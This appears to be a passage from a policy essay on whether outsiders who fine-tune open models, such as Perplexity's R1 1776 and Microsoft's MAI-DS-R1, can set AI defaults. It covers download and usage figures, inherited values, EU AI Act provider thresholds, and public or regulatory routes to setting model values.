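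There is less evidence for larger models. Of the modified models that 10a Labs counted, 41% had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a figure it marks as speculative, compared with 4.0 × 10²⁴ for the May 2025 version of R1. No outsider has published a model trained with close to GPT-5's computation after changing its values. But OpenAI also shapes GPT-5's conduct through post-training, so a model of that scale clearly can take on new values after pretraining. It is unclear whether a hobbyist could afford to do this.

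The computing cost would rise roughly in proportion to the number of active parameters, so retuning a model with ten times as many on the same small dataset would still cost thousands of dollars, not millions.

### Downloads, hosts and users

Perplexity's R1 1776 is the best-known retuned model. In November 2025, its Hugging Face page showed 57,030 downloads over the previous month. By comparison, OpenAI reported in 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, and six times as many monthly web visits and mobile sessions as the next largest AI app. The Information reported that ChatGPT had close to a billion weekly users by late July.

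These figures are in different units, so dividing one by the other would give a meaningless ratio. A download is a transfer of files, which may happen automatically whenever a server starts. A company that downloads the model once may serve it to thousands of customers who don't appear in the download count. A weekly active user is a person, or at least an account, that used the service in the past week.

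For R1 1776 to have reached as many people as ChatGPT, the average download that month would have had to serve about 16,000 users a week. A few downloads by large hosts might have served that many, but the average download is very unlikely to have done so.

Comparing retuned models with each other avoids the problem of units. An October 2025 copy of the page for Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1 lists 284 downloads in the previous month. The figure for Perplexity's R1 1776 a month later was about 200 times as high. Both models started from R1 and answered nearly all questions on blocked topics, and in Microsoft's tests its own model was better in most respects. Perplexity released its model two months earlier and got far more publicity. Quality evidently has little to do with how many people download a retuned model.

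In December 2025, Ollama's library showed 156,400 downloads of R1 1776 since its release, compared with 868,000 for DeepScaleR, a small model retuned to be better at mathematics, and 632,900 for OpenThinker, another reasoning model derived from R1. People may care more about mathematics than about Chinese censorship. Hardware is at least as good an explanation, because DeepScaleR has 1.5 billion parameters and would run on almost any laptop, while the smaller of the two R1 1776 models has 70 billion. By June 2026, Ollama's count for R1 1776 had risen to 405,500, so people were still downloading it more than a year after its release.

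A model too large for most people's computers needs a host, and hosts can stop serving it. OpenRouter's *Microsoft AI*, a listing for MAI-DS-R1, dates the model's release there to 21 April 2025 and notes that no provider has served it since 12 December, less than eight months later. Anyone can still download the weights, but running them around the clock costs tens of thousands of dollars a month. Hosts also retire unmodified models once better ones appear, so MAI-DS-R1 may have been dropped more because of R1's age than because of low demand for Microsoft's changes. Either way, a retuner who wants to keep a default in use has to repeat the work on newer models. Original developers have to do the same, but their products help pay for it.

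No published figures appear to exist for the share of all conversations that retuned models handle, but the available counts suggest that it is small. Some of the people in those conversations never looked for a retuned model. 10a Labs found 110 applications that mention the messaging service Telegram and run uncensored models through ordinary chat accounts. Anyone who messages one of these bots gets whatever defaults its maker left in it.

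### Who controls the service

OpenAI's reach comes from its product, ChatGPT, and only indirectly from having trained the model inside it. A laboratory that pretrained an excellent model but had no app, customers or agreement with a phone maker would set the default for hardly anyone. In the feasibility premise, developers are the only people who can set defaults, which confuses training a model with controlling a widely used product. At the fifth level, someone needs a model they can alter and control of a service that many people already use.

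Many organisations that have never pretrained a model control such a service. Venice.ai paid for a retuned model and made it the default for its customers. It also sells access to GPT-5.4 and Claude, one sign that services now commonly choose among other companies' models. A phone manufacturer, a school system or a health service could do what Venice did. If a trade union with 300,000 members put a retuned model in the app that members use to check their contracts, it would set the default for that app, regardless of any changes to ChatGPT.

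A defender of the premise can answer that these are minor channels, since most people use assistants through a handful of very large products, and the companies behind several of them train their own models. This is a good objection, and the usage figures support it. But it describes market share, which can change without anyone learning anything new about training, and it gives no reason why a developer's values should be the ones in the product. Similarly, an electricity company can supply nearly every household because of its network, even though other companies also know how to generate power.

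Market share also limits what retuning can do for people who dislike the usual defaults. They can switch to another model, and switching gets easier as outsiders make more good alternatives, but it doesn't change the defaults other people get. If someone worries that a billion people get the same framing of a war, a better-framed model with 57,000 downloads does little to address that.

### Inherited values

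Another objection is that retuners edit values more than they set them. Perplexity decided how R1 1776 would discuss about 300 topics, but DeepSeek's training still determines how it comforts a grieving user or what it assumes about marriage. Microsoft used 460,000 examples to retune R1 into MAI-DS-R1, and still warns on the model card that it may retain biases from the original, "particularly around cultural and demographic aspects".

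O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, which concluded that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them. On that view, the values an outsider adds are superficial. This is compatible with Lin's point that post-training is not a detachable layer, because even a small change can be hard to remove cleanly. Lin adds that different fine-tuned versions of one base model can behave quite differently, which is what matters to the person using them.

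If fine-tuning is superficial, so are many of the values that developers choose. Anthropic trains Claude toward its constitution after pretraining, on top of whatever the model absorbed from other people's writing. American companies' models assume American institutions in English but hardly ever in Chinese, and nobody at those companies chose that pattern. Some models also inherit habits from other developers' models, as WizardLM did when its makers trained it on ChatGPT's answers. If setting a model's values requires choosing all of them, no developer has done it.

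A more sensible standard is whether someone can decide what a model does on the matters they care about and leave the rest unchanged. By that standard, Perplexity set R1 1776's answers on censored topics, with some mistakes. Maiya and colleagues went further, because training three companies' models on the same short constitution made the models' preferred traits far more alike.

Original developers keep one advantage over people who fine-tune their models, because they choose the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, so a developer who is already pretraining a model can shape its data with little extra computation. An outsider would have to repeat the pretraining to get the same effect. The advantage is clearest for a model's knowledge. How much it helps with values is uncertain, because filtering out toxic text did not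 reliably make models harder to retrain. A developer can also search the training data for the source of a strange answer, while someone fine-tuning the model usually has to guess.

### When a retuner becomes legally responsible

The EU has had to decide when someone who changes a model takes on the duties of the company that made it. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it, tell businesses that build on it what it can do, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider can be a person, a company, a public authority or another body. An organisation that commissions a model from another and puts it on the market under its own name is the provider.

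Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies an existing model becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the danger that the most powerful models pose to society at large). The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that takes more than a third of the computation used for the original training.

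Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the one-third threshold would be about 1.3 × 10²⁴. By the formula used earlier for training compute, the modifier would need to train on about 6 trillion tokens to reach it. Microsoft's 460,000 examples would have had to average 13 million tokens each. The 500 billion tokens that AI Singapore used on one version of Gemma would be only a twelfth of the amount needed.

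If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation went into the original model, the European Commission sets the threshold at a third of a fixed figure instead. For an ordinary general-purpose model, this threshold is 3.3 × 10²² operations, or about 150 billion tokens for a model like R1. A typical value retuning is still thousands of times too small to reach it. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that modifiers are meant to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and even then it limits their duties to documenting the modification.

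The Commission's list does not include a change of values. Someone could reverse a model's position on every contested question in European politics without becoming its provider, as long as its abilities stayed the same. If Perplexity released R1 1776 in Europe today, the guidelines would not require the company to publish a summary of the 40,000 answers used in training, although outsiders would most need to see those answers. A company that builds a retuned model into a product may have separate duties as the provider of an AI system, and other laws still apply.

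The computation test sensibly spares hobbyists from paperwork, but it is a poor measure of how much a model has changed, since fine-tuning can remove nearly all of a model's refusals with very little computation. For a very capable model, removing them might well alter the systemic risk. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could look at such a case individually. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

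The basic duties don't require anyone to approve a model's values. DeepSeek probably qualifies for the open-source exemption, but it would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of R1's training content. A retuner mostly has no such duties, and neither needs a mandate from users before deciding how a model should describe a war. The moral objection therefore applies to both. Perplexity's skill gave it no more authority over R1's account of Chinese history than DeepSeek had. Abiri's complaint that transparency does not amount to legitimacy applies to outsiders at least as much as to Anthropic, and many outsiders aren't even transparent.

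Retuning does weaken one argument for the developer's authority. If somebody has to do a job and only one party can, that is some reason to let them do it. Once several parties can do it, people have to choose between them on other grounds, such as whether users agreed to the values, whether anyone can complain and get an answer, and who is liable for bad advice. Outsiders have a reasonable claim on the first ground when people pick a model knowing what its maker changed, but very little when people use the model through a Telegram bot that doesn't mention the changes.

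### Companies, publics and regulators

Perplexity and Microsoft are AI companies, so they are counterexamples only if the premise means that no one but a model's original developer can set its values. If it means that only the AI industry can, their success is consistent with the premise and shows that one part of the industry can overrule another.

The better evidence against the broader reading comes from smaller projects. Hartford removed refusals, Graham and colleagues shifted a model's politics, and Maiya and colleagues trained whole characters into models, though some of Maiya's team worked at AI companies or institutes. AI Singapore has handled far larger training runs but focused them on languages. Together, these groups have shown nearly all the abilities that a city council or a patients' association would need, but no such body has yet combined them.

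The council wouldn't have to employ the engineers. Venice bought its retuning, and the AI Act already covers public authorities that have models developed for them. The council would still need to decide what it wanted, which is hard for any body that represents people who disagree. It would also need someone independent to test the result, and a service that residents use. The 2023 experiment with about 1,000 Americans suggests that agreeing on principles is manageable, though the participants had no say in what Anthropic released.

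Regulators can set defaults more directly, by telling developers what to train. China already does this. Its "Core Socialist Values" requirement gave the state a large part in choosing the values that Perplexity later removed from R1. Such a rule reaches every user of a service at once, and the state doesn't have to train or host a model. China's rule is also the clearest case of a body setting a default that, in the view of most of R1's foreign critics, it has no right to set.
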